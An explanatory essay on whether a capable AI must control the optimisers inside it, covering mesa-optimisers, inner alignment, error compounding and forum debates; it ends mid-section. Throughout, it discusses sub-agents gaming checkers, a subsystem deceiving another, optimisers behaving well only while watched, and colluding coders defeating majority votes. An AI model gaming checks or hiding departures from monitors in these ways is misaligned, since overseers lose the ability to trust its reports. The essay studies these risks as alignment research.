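# Must a highly capable AI control the optimisers inside it?

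## The claim and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Most of the field concerns the relation between people and a machine, but part of it concerns relations inside the machine. Developers build modern AI systems by machine learning, in which they choose a measure of success and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the system scores well. The trained system may run searches of its own, for instance by comparing plans before it acts. It may also start other AI programs and give them parts of its work. Each of these searches and programs is an optimiser, a process that looks among options for those that score well on some objective, and their objectives may not all agree.

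Some people hold that a very capable system could not go for long without keeping its own optimisers on its own goals, because it would keep failing at whatever it attempted. The control requirement is the claim that a system without such control cannot be highly and generally capable, where general capability means the ability to succeed at a wide range of difficult tasks. If the claim is true, a machine too disorderly to control its parts is probably also too weak to be a great danger, and any machine strong enough to be very dangerous has already solved a problem that worries alignment researchers. If it is false, a machine can be highly capable without controlling its optimisers.

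Suppose a laboratory asks an AI research manager whether a new coating protects steel pipes better than the old one. The manager launches three helpers: a literature searcher that finds earlier studies, a coder that writes the program to analyse the laboratory's measurements, and a checker that looks for mistakes in the other two helpers' work. The intended goal, meaning what the designers or users meant the system to do, is a correct answer about the coating. If the coder instead searches for any program that the checker will pass, its work will be reliable only where the checker is good at catching faults.

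The manager together with its helpers is the containing system, and the coder is a sub-optimiser, an optimiser that runs as part of a larger system. The manager controls the coder if it can reliably set the coder's goal and can notice and correct departures from that goal. Ordinary mistakes are compatible with control, because a coder that writes a bug while aiming at a correct analysis is poor at coding but still has the right goal.

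### The argument in "Doom doubts"

The plainest statement of the control requirement is in *Doom doubts*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI alignment. The post replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gave 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities about as broad as a human's, would be lethal if built. *Doom doubts* argues against one group of those reasons in four steps.

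1. Delegation is an old problem. Anyone who gives a task to someone else has to see that the other person does it, and does it in an acceptable way. People have coped with this since the first tribes, so an advanced AI would not face it from a blank slate.
2. Humans and the AI want the same thing here. Neither wants an agent that achieves its own sub-goal and thwarts the overall mission.
3. The whole has more resources than any part. An AI with only a few agents could do their work itself and spare itself the trouble of aligning them, so an AI that delegates will have many. Each will then hold a small fraction of the total power, which should leave the AI plenty with which to monitor and correct them.
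4. An AI that does not solve the problem, with or without human help, will not reach superintelligence, the condition of being far more capable than humans in nearly every field. A superintelligence gets things done as planned. A system that cannot stop its own agents from doing what it agrees is off the mission is no superintelligence.

The third step is weaker than it looks because it depends on supervision taking far fewer resources than the work being supervised, and the post gives no argument for that. If the AI keeps a share *k* of its resources for oversight and divides the rest equally among *n* agents, each agent has (1 − *k*)/*n* of the total, and the oversight available per agent is *k*/*n*. The ratio of oversight to agent resources is therefore *k*/(1 − *k*), whatever the value of *n*. An AI that keeps half its computing power can match each agent's effort with an equal effort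 of supervision, whether it has three agents or three thousand. Large numbers help the AI only if few agents go astray at a time, or if those that do cannot combine.

In the fourth step, things go as planned according to the superintelligence's own understanding of the plan, and the post leaves aside whether people would want that plan. So the claim concerns the system's pursued goal, which is what its behaviour in fact aims at. A research manager that aims at reports the laboratory will find flattering, and keeps all three helpers firmly to that aim, would fully meet the control requirement, yet the laboratory would get a bad answer about its pipes. Even if every step of the argument held, then, a superintelligence could still be unsafe. The argument would rule out only trouble from agents that the superintelligence itself regarded as departing from its plan.

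### Optimisers and their objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary used in this debate. Hubinger and colleagues use "optimiser" only for a system that internally searches through options and scores them against an objective that the system itself represents. Producing good results is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search was done by its designer. Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal workings, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to tell whether a given neural network is one, especially since there is no general and precise definition of optimisation.

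The base optimiser is the training process that selects a model. It is usually gradient descent, which changes the network's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that improves the score. Its criterion is the base objective, which programmers specify. If the trained model itself performs optimisation, it is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and its criterion is the mesa-objective. This is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores during training, and nobody specifies it.

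A goal can therefore go wrong in two places. Suppose a developer trains the research manager on thousands of old questions and rewards it whenever its report matches an answer key. Outer alignment is agreement between the training objective and what people want, and it fails if the key is full of errors. Inner alignment is agreement between the training objective and the objective that the trained model pursues, and it could fail even if the key is perfect. If the most-cited paper happened to be right on every training question, a manager that looks for the truth and one that looks for the most-cited view would earn identical scores, so training would not favour either.

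Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a maze. An agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red, so the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Later the agent enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It may go to the doors, or it may navigate expertly to the red objects. The usual name for the bad outcome is goal misgeneralisation, which means that a model stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

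Why would training produce a model that searches at all, when it could produce a large stock of good habits? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let *N* be the number of different situations the system will meet, each of which calls for its own policy. Let *P* be the total optimisation that training can supply, in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let *x* be the amount of search that the model does for itself when it meets a situation, and *f*(*x*) the amount of training needed to build a model that can search that much. Training has to spread what is left over all *N* situations, while the model can spend all of its own search on the situation in front of it. The best choice is

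$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

At an interior maximum, *f*′(*x*) = *N*. If each further bit of search takes more training than the last, a more varied world favours a network that does more searching. A network that plays noughts and crosses can manage with fixed rules, but search is more likely to help an AI research manager that gets an unfamiliar question every morning. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical model rests on questionable simplifications, and they wrote before there was much to test it on.

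The picture since then is mixed. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) repeats the general argument and extends it to models trained only to predict the next word. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more reassuring about this kind of training, reporting that it has continued to produce predictors rather than agents even after a great deal of scaling. That finding covers only purely predictive training, so it is little evidence about a system like the research manager if its developer then rewards it for finishing projects.

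### Three ways to contain an optimiser

"An optimiser that the system contains" may refer to the whole trained model. The containing system is then the entire machine-learning set-up, and the research manager is the optimiser inside it. The 2019 paper uses "mesa-optimiser" in this sense. It warns readers that the word does not mean a subsystem or subagent within the network, and describes a mesa-optimiser as "simply a neural network that is implementing some optimization process". Recent papers, such as the AI governance paper *Institutional AI* (2026), still apply the word to the learned model itself.

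The phrase may instead refer to a search process inside the model. When the manager works out how to divide a project, part of its network may compare possible divisions and pick the one that scores best on some criterion. This process arose from training, not from a decision by the manager. It has no budget of its own and perhaps no clear boundary.

It may also refer to an agent that the system launches, such as the coder. Here the manager writes the agent's instructions, reads its output, and can shut it down.

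"Control" could mean very different things in each case. The coder has a supervisor with a plan and the means to enforce it. An inner search has, at most, the rest of the same network to control it, and that may or may not be able to detect what the search is scoring. The trained model as a whole is shaped by gradient descent, which has no plan or interests and stops when training ends. After that, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the model's behaviour no longer depends on the base objective.

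*Doom doubts* treats these cases as one. It uses "mesa-optimizer" and "agent" as synonyms, and its second and third steps make sense only for launched agents, since they need an AI that already has a mission, shares out resources and watches for deviations. The passages it tries to answer are about training. In the version of *AGI ruin* on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), point 16 is that training hard on an exact objective does not create a system that keeps pursuing it in new surroundings. Point 17 is that no one has a general method for putting a chosen inner property into a system or verifying that it is there. A research manager could control its three helpers perfectly and still illustrate both points, because the goal it holds them to might not be the one it was supposed to learn. In the discussion under *Doom doubts*, after a commenter had explained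 the original meaning, the post's author accepted that the trouble with agents was only "a sub-issue" of inner alignment.

The slip is understandable. The author took the idea from Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, which introduces a mesa-optimiser as an optimiser "one level down from you". In its chain of examples, evolution produced a brain that seeks food and sex, and a person with such a brain made a spreadsheet to decide whom to date. It also describes an education department that relies on teachers, who teach to the test. A reader who meets brains and teachers side by side could easily suppose that the remedies for one will work on the other, although brains come from a blind selection process and teachers are staff who can be inspected and dismissed. Even Hubinger and colleagues describe mesa-optimisation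 at one point as "delegation of optimization work", and they allow that some of their reasoning carries over to an intelligent agent that chooses to create a subagent.

One system can be in both positions. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a proposal in which AI services develop further AI services in a long chain. They observe that a service in the middle could be both a mesa-optimiser relative to the service above it and the maker of the one below. The research manager is in this position if it trains its own coder.

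The control requirement concerns inner searches and launched agents, which are sub-optimisers because they run as parts of a larger system. The trained model as a whole is not a sub-optimiser of itself, and whether training gave it the right goal is the ordinary question of inner alignment. A successor that the manager builds to replace itself is not part of the manager either, although the manager would face a similar difficulty in passing on its goals.

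### A definition or a prediction

*Doom doubts* makes two claims in its fourth step. The first is that an AI which fails to control its agents will not become a superintelligence. The second is that such an AI is not a superintelligence, because a superintelligence gets things done as planned. The first claim is about causes and the second is about what "superintelligence" means, so they need different kinds of support.

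Suppose the manager's coder keeps slipping faulty programs past the checker. On the definitional reading, a manager that lets this happen does not count as a highly capable research manager, whatever its other abilities. No experiment could refute that, since any system offered as a counterexample would fail to qualify. For the same reason, the definition offers little comfort. It does not rule out a system that fails to qualify but can still design a weapon or break into a bank. The worry about such systems does not depend on calling them "superintelligence".

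On the causal reading, loss of control limits what the manager can achieve, because wrong results feed into later projects, supervision uses up the budget, and the developer stops assigning it hard problems. This claim would be false if someone found a system that does very well across a wide range of difficult tasks even though its sub-optimisers regularly pursue their own goals. It would be in doubt if the damage from such sub-optimisers proved small or easy to contain.

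The causal claim also comes in several strengths. Control might be necessary for a system to become highly capable, or only for it to stay so. These requirements differ because a developer could keep the inner optimisers in order while the AI was learning and then withdraw. *Doom doubts* allows for human help while the AI is becoming capable, so its version of the claim does not require the AI itself to do the controlling, and it applies only to superintelligence. Many systems well short of that level could still be better than any human at some dangerous task. The claim that they too must control their inner optimisers is considerably bolder, and it needs evidence about how much disorder a capable system can tolerate.

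## The case that a capable system must control its parts

On the simplest proposal, loss of control keeps a system from becoming highly capable because small failures add up over a long task.

### Errors compound

Suppose the research manager splits a large project into 100 steps and delegates each one to a helper. A single bad step spoils the final report. Each helper pursues its step as intended with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 steps go as intended is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the probability for each step were 0.999, the chance would be about 90%.

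The manager can get from the first figure to the second without better helpers. If it catches and repairs nine in every ten departures, only one step in a thousand stays wrong. Control mostly means supervision of this quality, and with it the manager usually succeeds at projects of this length instead of usually failing.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round and ask how long a task a system can manage. If every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and the system never repairs a mistake, then the length at which its success rate falls to *s* is

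$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A system with a 0.99 chance of success at each step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and a system with a 0.999 chance can manage about 693. To have an even chance at a task of *n* essential steps, a system must keep its departure rate to about 0.69/*n* or less. That is roughly seven in a thousand for a 100-step task and seven in a hundred thousand for a 10,000-step task. A departure rate that is tolerable on short tasks will usually make a system fail at long enough ones, so the argument applies particularly to very capable systems, which are expected to finish long tasks.

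Correcting errors at every step can greatly extend that length. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe a system that played the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves, and a system that gets 1% of its moves wrong would fail, on average, after about a hundred. Their system gave each move to a separate AI agent, chose each move by a vote among repeated attempts, and finished without an error.

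These were ordinary mistakes, but the same arithmetic applies to goals. A delegated step succeeds only if the helper has the right goal and is skilled enough to achieve it. If helpers have the right goal 99% of the time, then under the same assumptions a 100-step project can succeed at most 37% of the time, however skilled the helpers are.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions, though. Many tasks have inessential steps. A wasted literature search, for example, takes an hour of the manager's time but doesn't harm the answer. A project that could absorb any three departures would succeed about 98% of the time at the original probability of 0.99.

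Independence matters even more. Suppose all 100 helpers are copies of one model, and one project in a hundred has some feature that sends every copy off course. Each step still goes as intended with probability 0.99, but the project now succeeds 99% of the time. If departures instead never coincided, every project would contain exactly one and fail. At 0.999 per step, the same two extremes give success rates of 99.9% and 90%. So the 90% figure hardly depends on independence, while the 37% figure could have been anything from 0% to 99%. Good control therefore guarantees that departures will seldom ruin a 100-step project, but the argument that control is required also needs poor control to lead to failure, and these examples show only that it can.

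In practice the steps are seldom independent. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for checking what agents hand to one another, treats multiplying probabilities as useful only for intuition, because later agents build on earlier agents' outputs. For example, an invented discount leads to a wrong invoice. Sinha and colleagues found something similar inside single models. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones, and using a larger model did not prevent this. Models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided the effect. How far a fault spreads also depends on its kind. When *OrchestraBench* (2026) injected faults into a chain of calculations, the agent recovered fully from a broken tool,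 but conflicting outputs from sub-agents corrupted every later stage.

Evidence on how real agents' success rates fall with task length is more favourable to them than the simple calculation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used results from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by the time a human would take to do them. He suggested that each agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human time, as one would expect if tasks consist of many essential subtasks in a row. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success.

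Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate fell over the course of a task for every model tested. Hamilton's curve has a parameter *k*, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is less than 1 if it declines. Its value was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If a task is ten times as long as one an agent completes half the time, the agent's chance of success would be 0.1% with a constant rate, about 6% with a *k* of 0.6, and about 20% with the human value.

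The failure rate could decline like this even if agents don't notice and repair their own errors, as Ord had already pointed out in 2025. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average rate across tasks declines even when the rate on each task is constant. METR's results also count failures of every kind, so they are weak evidence about departures from a goal.

### How good the checks have to be

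Catching and repairing nine departures in ten is a demanding standard. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for imperfect checks. Let *c* be the share of bad steps that the checker flags and *r* the share of those that it then repairs. Let *f* be the share of good steps that it flags by mistake, and *b* the share of these false alarms in which the attempted repair breaks something. The probability that a step ends up right is

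$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)\,cr.$$

The nine-in-ten case is *cr* = 0.9 with no breakage, which raises the success rate per step from 0.99 to 0.999. Dastidar tested a business-analysis agent made by Dastidar's own company on 400 spreadsheet tasks and estimated a catch rate of about 0.20 and a repair rate of about 0.75, so *cr* was only 0.15. In a 100-step chain, those rates would raise the chance of success from 37% to about 43%, but this is only an illustration because they were measured on whole tasks.

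False alarms can make a checker do more harm than good. If 99% of steps are already good, a checker that catches and repairs nine in ten of the bad ones still does net harm if it spoils more than about 0.9% of the good ones. Dastidar saw no such damage. The choice of checker also mattered. In a preliminary trial, checks by a separately trained checker rescued six spreadsheets, while checks by the model that had made the spreadsheets rescued two.

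Managing helpers is also difficult because the manager often sees only what they send back. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) examined web-search systems in which a helper could fail to open a page without reporting it, and the model in charge would send the same request again.

So the compounding argument needs better supervision than this product had, at least for spreadsheets. One could take that as a reason to doubt that control is achievable, or to think that systems without it will stay limited. Both readings depend on the catch rate being a fixed property of the checker, but it may be lower for a misdirected optimiser, which, unlike a faulty spreadsheet, may look for a way past the check.

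### Threats from within

Theories of rational action usually place the agent outside the world it acts on, like someone playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties that arise when the agent is inside that world and made of the same kind of material. Such an agent has parts that can work against it. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "subsystem alignment" for the task of preventing this.

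An agent may have parts with different aims partly because it has to break a hard problem into smaller ones. An agent that builds houses, for example, may start a subsystem that deals with stairs. Eventually the agent has split the problem as far as it knows how and has to use trial and error. It then searches through a large space of possible solutions, some of which may be optimisers themselves. Machine learning already works like this. Demski and Garrabrant observe that it is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the translation system directly.

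Giving every subsystem the whole goal would defeat the purpose of having subsystems. The stair-builder is useful because it works on a smaller problem than the house. If it had to weigh everything that matters about the house, the agent would contain a second house-builder and save no work. The stair-builder therefore needs a goal that is about stairs but still tied to the house, so that it pursues that goal only as part of building a house.

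Nobody has a general method for writing such a goal. Demski and Garrabrant ask how one can tell a subsystem to "do X" rather than to convince the wider system that it is doing X. The research manager has this problem with its coder. It cannot hand over the whole question of whether the coating protects pipes, so it asks for an analysis that passes the checker, and the coder may find it easier to pass the checker than to do the analysis properly.

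This changes the compounding calculation, because the coder's departures now come from how the manager divided the work, rather than from random slips once in a hundred steps. The checker will tend to miss them, because the coder is searching for programs that pass. As the coder improves, *c* falls. If it falls far enough, the manager is back at 37% while its records show almost no faults.

In a second example from Demski and Garrabrant, the conflict is between two parts of one agent. One part, the epistemic subsystem, only tries to form accurate beliefs. The other, the instrumental subsystem, relies on the first part's beliefs to judge its own progress. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may do best by fooling it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a straw design and admit that treating the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals is not very realistic.

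Still, this example bears most directly on capability. An AI research manager whose planner had corrupted its picture of the project would make bad decisions by its own standards. It might stop testing the coating because it wrongly believed the tests were finished. Such errors would hurt a system whatever its goal, even a goal no human would endorse, so the example fits the version of the claim in *Doom doubts*, which concerns the system's own plan.

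### Relative scale

The problem arises because one of the two subsystems outgrows the other. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) had earlier called a system robust to relative scale if it does not depend on its subsystems being similarly powerful, a property this design lacks. He gives the example of an AI in which a suggester proposes plans and a verifier checks them for problems. If only the suggester grows stronger, it may propose plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Demski and Garrabrant add an example from existing machine learning. A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other, and training can fail if one gets so strong that the other has nothing left to learn from.

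A commenter on Garrabrant's post, adamShimi, doubted that this kind of robustness was as basic as the others the post describes. He argued that there is no general reason to expect components to differ greatly in power, especially when the same procedure trains both. That seems a fair point about two parts of one network that developed together, but it applies less to launched agents. A developer can quickly change the balance of power between them by replacing the coder with this month's model and leaving last year's checker in place.

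Demski and Garrabrant advise that an agent with intelligent parts should not count on outsmarting them unless there is a strong account of why it always can. *Doom doubts* counts on something very close to this when it relies on the AI's greater resources. Those resources help with supervision only if they let the AI detect what an agent inside it is really doing. A manager with ten times the coder's computing power could still miss a fault that the coder chose because it was hard to see.

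Watching the subsystem for longer may not help either, because an optimiser that can tell it is being tested has a reason to perform well until the test ends. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs of a given length print 1 for an enormously long time before their first 0. An observer who sees only the output cannot be certain that an unknown program of that length is safe without waiting longer than the slowest of these takes to print a 0, and this wait grows with program length faster than any computable function.

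This is a worst case that assumes the observer cannot understand the code, and most sub-optimisers are presumably very different. But it means that 99 good steps do not prove that the hundredth will be good, especially if that is the step where behaving differently would benefit the sub-optimiser most.

### Weak, contained or aligned

An embedded agent could try to reason without starting any intelligent subsystems. Failing that, Demski and Garrabrant's options are to keep the subsystems weak, contained, or fully aligned with its goals. The research manager could keep its coder weak by restricting it to a few standard statistical tests. It could contain the coder by letting it return only one number and blocking its access to the checker and the internet. Or it could align the coder by finding a way to give it the goal of producing a correct analysis.

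Only the last of these is control in the full sense, because the first two limit the damage from a wrong goal without setting a right one. Subsystem alignment therefore supports the control requirement only if we add the premise that a system whose parts are all weak or contained cannot be highly and generally capable.

That premise has some merit. A coder that knows only standard tests cannot invent the new analysis that unusual measurements require. The manager cannot learn why the coating failed from a single number. An agent needs open-ended search most when it does not know how to solve the problem, which is also when it is least able to say in advance what a safe solution looks like.

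But these are only reasons to expect some harm from conflict between parts, and the harm could be small. Demski and Garrabrant do not argue for the premise themselves. They think it might not be that hard to align subsystems that humans design entirely, or subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly, provided somebody first learns how to delegate goals robustly. They worry mostly about subsystems that arise by accident in a search. They also describe their subject as a puzzle about what agency is, and caution against tying each research problem directly to a particular failure. Their survey gives good grounds for thinking that conflict between parts is a persistent hazard, but they do not estimate how much of it a capable system could tolerate.

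### Competence and rivals

A highly capable system might avoid building an optimiser that will work against it, because doing so is a mistake and highly competent agents should make fewer mistakes. Peter Barnett develops this argument in *Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, a post about what happens when a learned optimiser creates another optimiser.

In one of his examples, an agent trains in a maze whose exit is always at position (10, 10), so it learns to head for that position instead of for exits in general. While running, the agent builds a route-finding algorithm that tries to get as far as possible from the origin, which is a similar but different goal. The agent's goal therefore differs from the designers' goal, and the algorithm's goal differs from the agent's. The control requirement concerns only the second difference.

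Barnett sees a difference between the two losses because gradient descent creates optimisers blindly, while an optimiser that understands its situation has strong incentives not to create a powerful rival. Such an optimiser will probably create another only on purpose and because it expects to benefit. He therefore distinguishes three regimes.

A system with low competence cannot create further optimisers, so there is nothing to align. A highly competent system can create them whenever they would be useful and can make sure that they share its goals. In between, there may be systems that can create an optimiser but cannot align it, or do not realise that creating it is a bad idea. Barnett compares them to humans who have the power to make dangerous technologies but may lack the wisdom to control them. He thinks competence is fairly likely to grow during training, so a system might start out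 unable to create optimisers and reach this middle level before training ends.

He concluded at the time that developers should avoid learned optimisers altogether. In a note added in 2023, he called the post "pretty confused and confusing" and said that avoiding learned optimisers now sounded to him like never building powerful AI. He did not single out the three regimes, but he said that the post fails to address important parts of the alignment problem. The regimes are best taken as a sketch of how things might go.

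Systems in the middle regime have sub-optimisers that they cannot align. Whether this refutes the control requirement depends on how far up the regime extends, and Barnett gives neither a measure of competence nor a place for either boundary. If systems learn to align their sub-optimisers before they become highly and generally capable, the regime contains only modestly capable systems and does not refute the requirement. If they learn afterwards, the requirement is false for some highly capable systems, though it might still hold for superintelligence.

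The lower boundary, at least, looks low for launched agents. Barnett thought further optimisers were most likely to appear where people give a model lasting resources, such as the ability to write and run its own programs. A model gains that ability as soon as the developer enables it. The research manager can start a coder without much intelligence, but it needs a good deal to tell whether the coder is cheating.

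The upper boundary is harder to place. The claim about the high regime is nearly true by definition if "competence" includes skill at aligning other optimisers. If it means general ability, the claim needs evidence that general ability brings alignment skill with it. People have high general ability by any ordinary standard, yet they can build optimisers that they do not know how to align. This is not a strict counterexample, because an AI is not part of the person who built it, but it suggests that general ability can far exceed skill at alignment.

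Having the right goal would not guarantee that a model controls the optimisers inside it either. One commenter on Barnett's post proposed that a solution should be "hereditary", with each model aligning the models it creates and teaching them to do the same. Barnett replied that a model with the right objective might still have a faulty way of searching, and so create a misaligned optimiser by mistake. He thought this was most likely partway through training.

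A prudent system can also abstain from creating rivals. If it knows that it cannot align a coder, it can write the program itself. It would then have no rival to control, and it could still be highly capable if it didn't need the help. But abstaining works only for agents that a system chooses to launch. It cannot prevent a search process that training has already built into the network.

The middle regime therefore limits the requirement more than it refutes it. Because departures compound, the departure rate a system can tolerate keeps falling as its tasks get longer, which gives some reason to expect the regime to end somewhere. But there is no reason to expect it to end before the system can do serious harm, and a system that could improve itself might not stay in the regime long enough for anyone to find out.

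## The case that loose control is enough

A manager doesn't need a helper with exactly the right goal if one with a slightly wrong goal can do little harm. Several commenters lean towards this view in their replies to *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), the LessWrong version of Demski and Garrabrant's discussion of conflict between subsystems. They mostly accept that a capable system may have parts with aims of their own, but they doubt that this has to cause much trouble.

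### Bounded sub-goals

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that the worry about competing parts seems to assume that every part has a long-term goal. A part could instead pursue its sub-goal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. He gave the example of writing a post. While he writes, he aims at a good post and seldom thinks about how it serves his wider goals, yet he doesn't recheck every word or pack as much information as possible into every sentence.

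Shah wasn't sure why not. His goal may have a built-in time limit, which would make the sub-goal fairly harmless even without supervision. Or he may judge any strategy he hasn't used before by his overall goals. That would be supervision, but it would take little effort because most of what a writer does is routine.

Time limits also help with Demski and Garrabrant's program that prints 1 for an enormously long time before its first 0. If the program always stops after an hour, an observer who watches for that hour sees everything it will do. MIRI's version of the text discusses limiting how much computation a program may use instead, since a treacherous optimiser presumably needs time to think. That limit doesn't remove the worst case, because a slightly longer program can still delay its first 0 for far longer. A deadline works better in this example because it ends the run, but it protects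 less well against a real helper, which gets a new question each time and may treat the next one differently.

Limits on action can make up for what a sub-goal leaves out. David Manheim, another commenter, pointed out that even a search for the truth can harm the larger goal. A self-driving car may lack data on whether hitting pedestrians at 35 miles per hour injures or kills them, but it should not hit people to find out. A rule against hitting people would prevent this without the data-collecting part having to represent all of the car's goals.

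Developers already give launched agents bounds of this sort. *Orchestration patterns*, a set of slides from the University of Texas at Austin, recommends giving each sub-agent a written contract with an objective, an output format, a list of tools and boundaries. In the slides' example, a sub-agent must find out why a schedule PDF is out of date. It may read certain folders but not edit files, and it must stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes. A job title such as "researcher" would not specify what counts as success or what to leave alone.

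Bounds prevent ambitious plans more effectively than they prevent cutting corners. Suppose the research manager gives its coder 12 minutes and a few standard statistical methods. The coder can't take over the laboratory's computers to write a perfect analysis, but it can drop the measurements that would make the checker flag a problem. That takes a few seconds, and leaving out odd measurements is a normal strategy.

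### Narrow channels

A commenter called nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models for a living, argued that engineers deal with imperfect goals all the time. Their models can affect the world only through an output channel, and engineers can easily put safety restrictions on that channel from outside the model. One of nostalgebraist's models only chooses which of a set of things to show a user. Nostalgebraist thought that not much could go wrong if someone replaced that model with a superhuman AGI and left the channel unchanged.

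The size of its output channel limits what even a clever component can do. A component that picks five articles out of twenty has 15,504 possible answers, or about 14 bits of choice. It can't insert a message into the articles or send anything to another computer. But the limit applies to each use, so a component that makes this choice every day for a million readers has about 14 million bits of choice a day, and could have a good deal of influence on what people believe.

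Manheim replied that the trouble with sub-goals arises however capable the component is. The system can't give the component its full objective, so the component may lack the information to solve the problem properly. A narrow channel limits the harm from a wrong choice of articles, but the component can still choose the wrong ones.

How tightly a component can be contained also depends on what the system needs from it. A narrow channel can carry a recommendation but not a new method of analysis. Some parts of a capable system can therefore be both very capable and tightly contained, but the coder needs a wider channel because it has to return a whole program. So nostalgebraist's example weakens, but does not refute, the premise that a system whose parts are all weak or contained cannot be highly capable.

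### People and firms

Humans are the usual example of capable systems with disorderly insides. Abe Dillon, also replying to Demski and Garrabrant, observed that people can hijack their own reward systems, most obviously with heroin, yet nobody concludes that humans aren't intelligent. He suggested that such failures "may just be hazards of intelligence". He said the same of false beliefs. A child does well to trust its elders, but if they all share a superstition, the child may grow up to reject the evidence against it.

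Heroin is an awkward example for this side, because addiction often limits what a person can achieve. A comment on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a page of brief notes on LessWrong, makes the point more generally, arguing that someone who goes after ice cream whenever they see it is less competent at other things, and will notice this and try to correct it. The comment adds that competent research needs at least some long-term goals, which give the researcher a reason to merge or remove the goals that interfere.

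The comment seems right that there is pressure, though it allows that the strength of that pressure varies. Plenty of people try for decades to stop procrastinating, fail, and do excellent work anyway. So human-level general ability is compatible with a lot of inner conflict, at least when the conflict wastes hours rather than causing deaths. Humans are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, since no human is superintelligent.

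Firms are larger and more capable than any person in them, and they build aircraft and run hospitals even though their employees have aims of their own. Employees want pay, promotion and free time as well as, sometimes, the success of the firm. A commenter called bfinn described how these separate aims cause problems. Middle managers with their own agendas alter information on its way up and down the chain. A committee of fellow directors typically designs the chief executive's pay, and only some of them may be shareholders. Hiring is itself a search for optimisers, and recruiters have their own incentives.

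bfinn didn't think business had solved the problem, but hoped that it might offer instructive failures or pieces of a solution. Manheim was doubtful. Economists study these conflicts in principal-agent theory, which asks how a principal, such as an owner, can get an agent, such as a manager, to act in the principal's interest. According to Manheim, the theory assumes that one can state the goal as a good metric. Owners can pay a sales team according to its sales. The research manager has no such measure of whether an analysis is right, and if it had one it could simply use it as the checker.

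Manheim listed ways to make metrics harder to game: secrecy, randomisation, diversification, and choosing the metric after the work is finished. The research manager could hide the checker's tests from the coder, draw them at random from a large set, use several kinds of test, or write new ones after the coder submits the program. These methods make it harder to pass the checker without a correct analysis. That may be all the manager needs, even though none of them gives the coder the right goal.

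The comparison with firms has limits. Employees and their bosses have roughly similar abilities, and firms also operate among auditors, courts and competitors that punish some of their failures. A coder much cleverer than its manager and checker would be in a position no employee has ever been in.

### Redundancy

A system can also put up with unreliable parts by using several for the same job. Suppose the manager gives the pipe measurements to three coders, each of which reaches the right conclusion with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The manager accepts whichever conclusion at least two of them reach. Either all three are right or exactly two are, so the probability of a correct result is

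$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.$$

Voting cuts the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%, and the manager doesn't need to know which coder was wrong or why. In a long project with 100 essential steps, each of which goes right 99% of the time, a vote of three at every step triples the work but raises the chance of overall success from 37% to about 97%.

The whole gain depends on how the coders' failures are related. The table keeps each coder's own reliability at 0.9 and varies only how their failures are related, except in the last row, where one coder can mislead another.

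| How the coders fail | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Never two at once | 100% |
| Independently | 97.2% |
| All three together | 90% |
| Always in pairs | 85% |
| Independently at first, but any coder that goes wrong wins over another | 72.9% |

Three copies of one model that share a blind spot are no better than a single coder. If failures come in pairs, voting is worse than using one coder, because each pair outvotes the coder that was right. The last row shows a simple form of collusion, in which the manager gets a correct result only if all three coders start out right, so adding coders makes failure more likely.

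Voting also relies on the coders usually being right. With three independent coders that are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. If the way the manager divides the work gives every coder a reason to game the checker, adding coders will only increase confidence in a wrong answer.

### Systems without a single director

The manager who counts the votes and the firm's board still provide some central direction. Some accounts of agency go further and describe capable systems in which no single part or level directs the rest.

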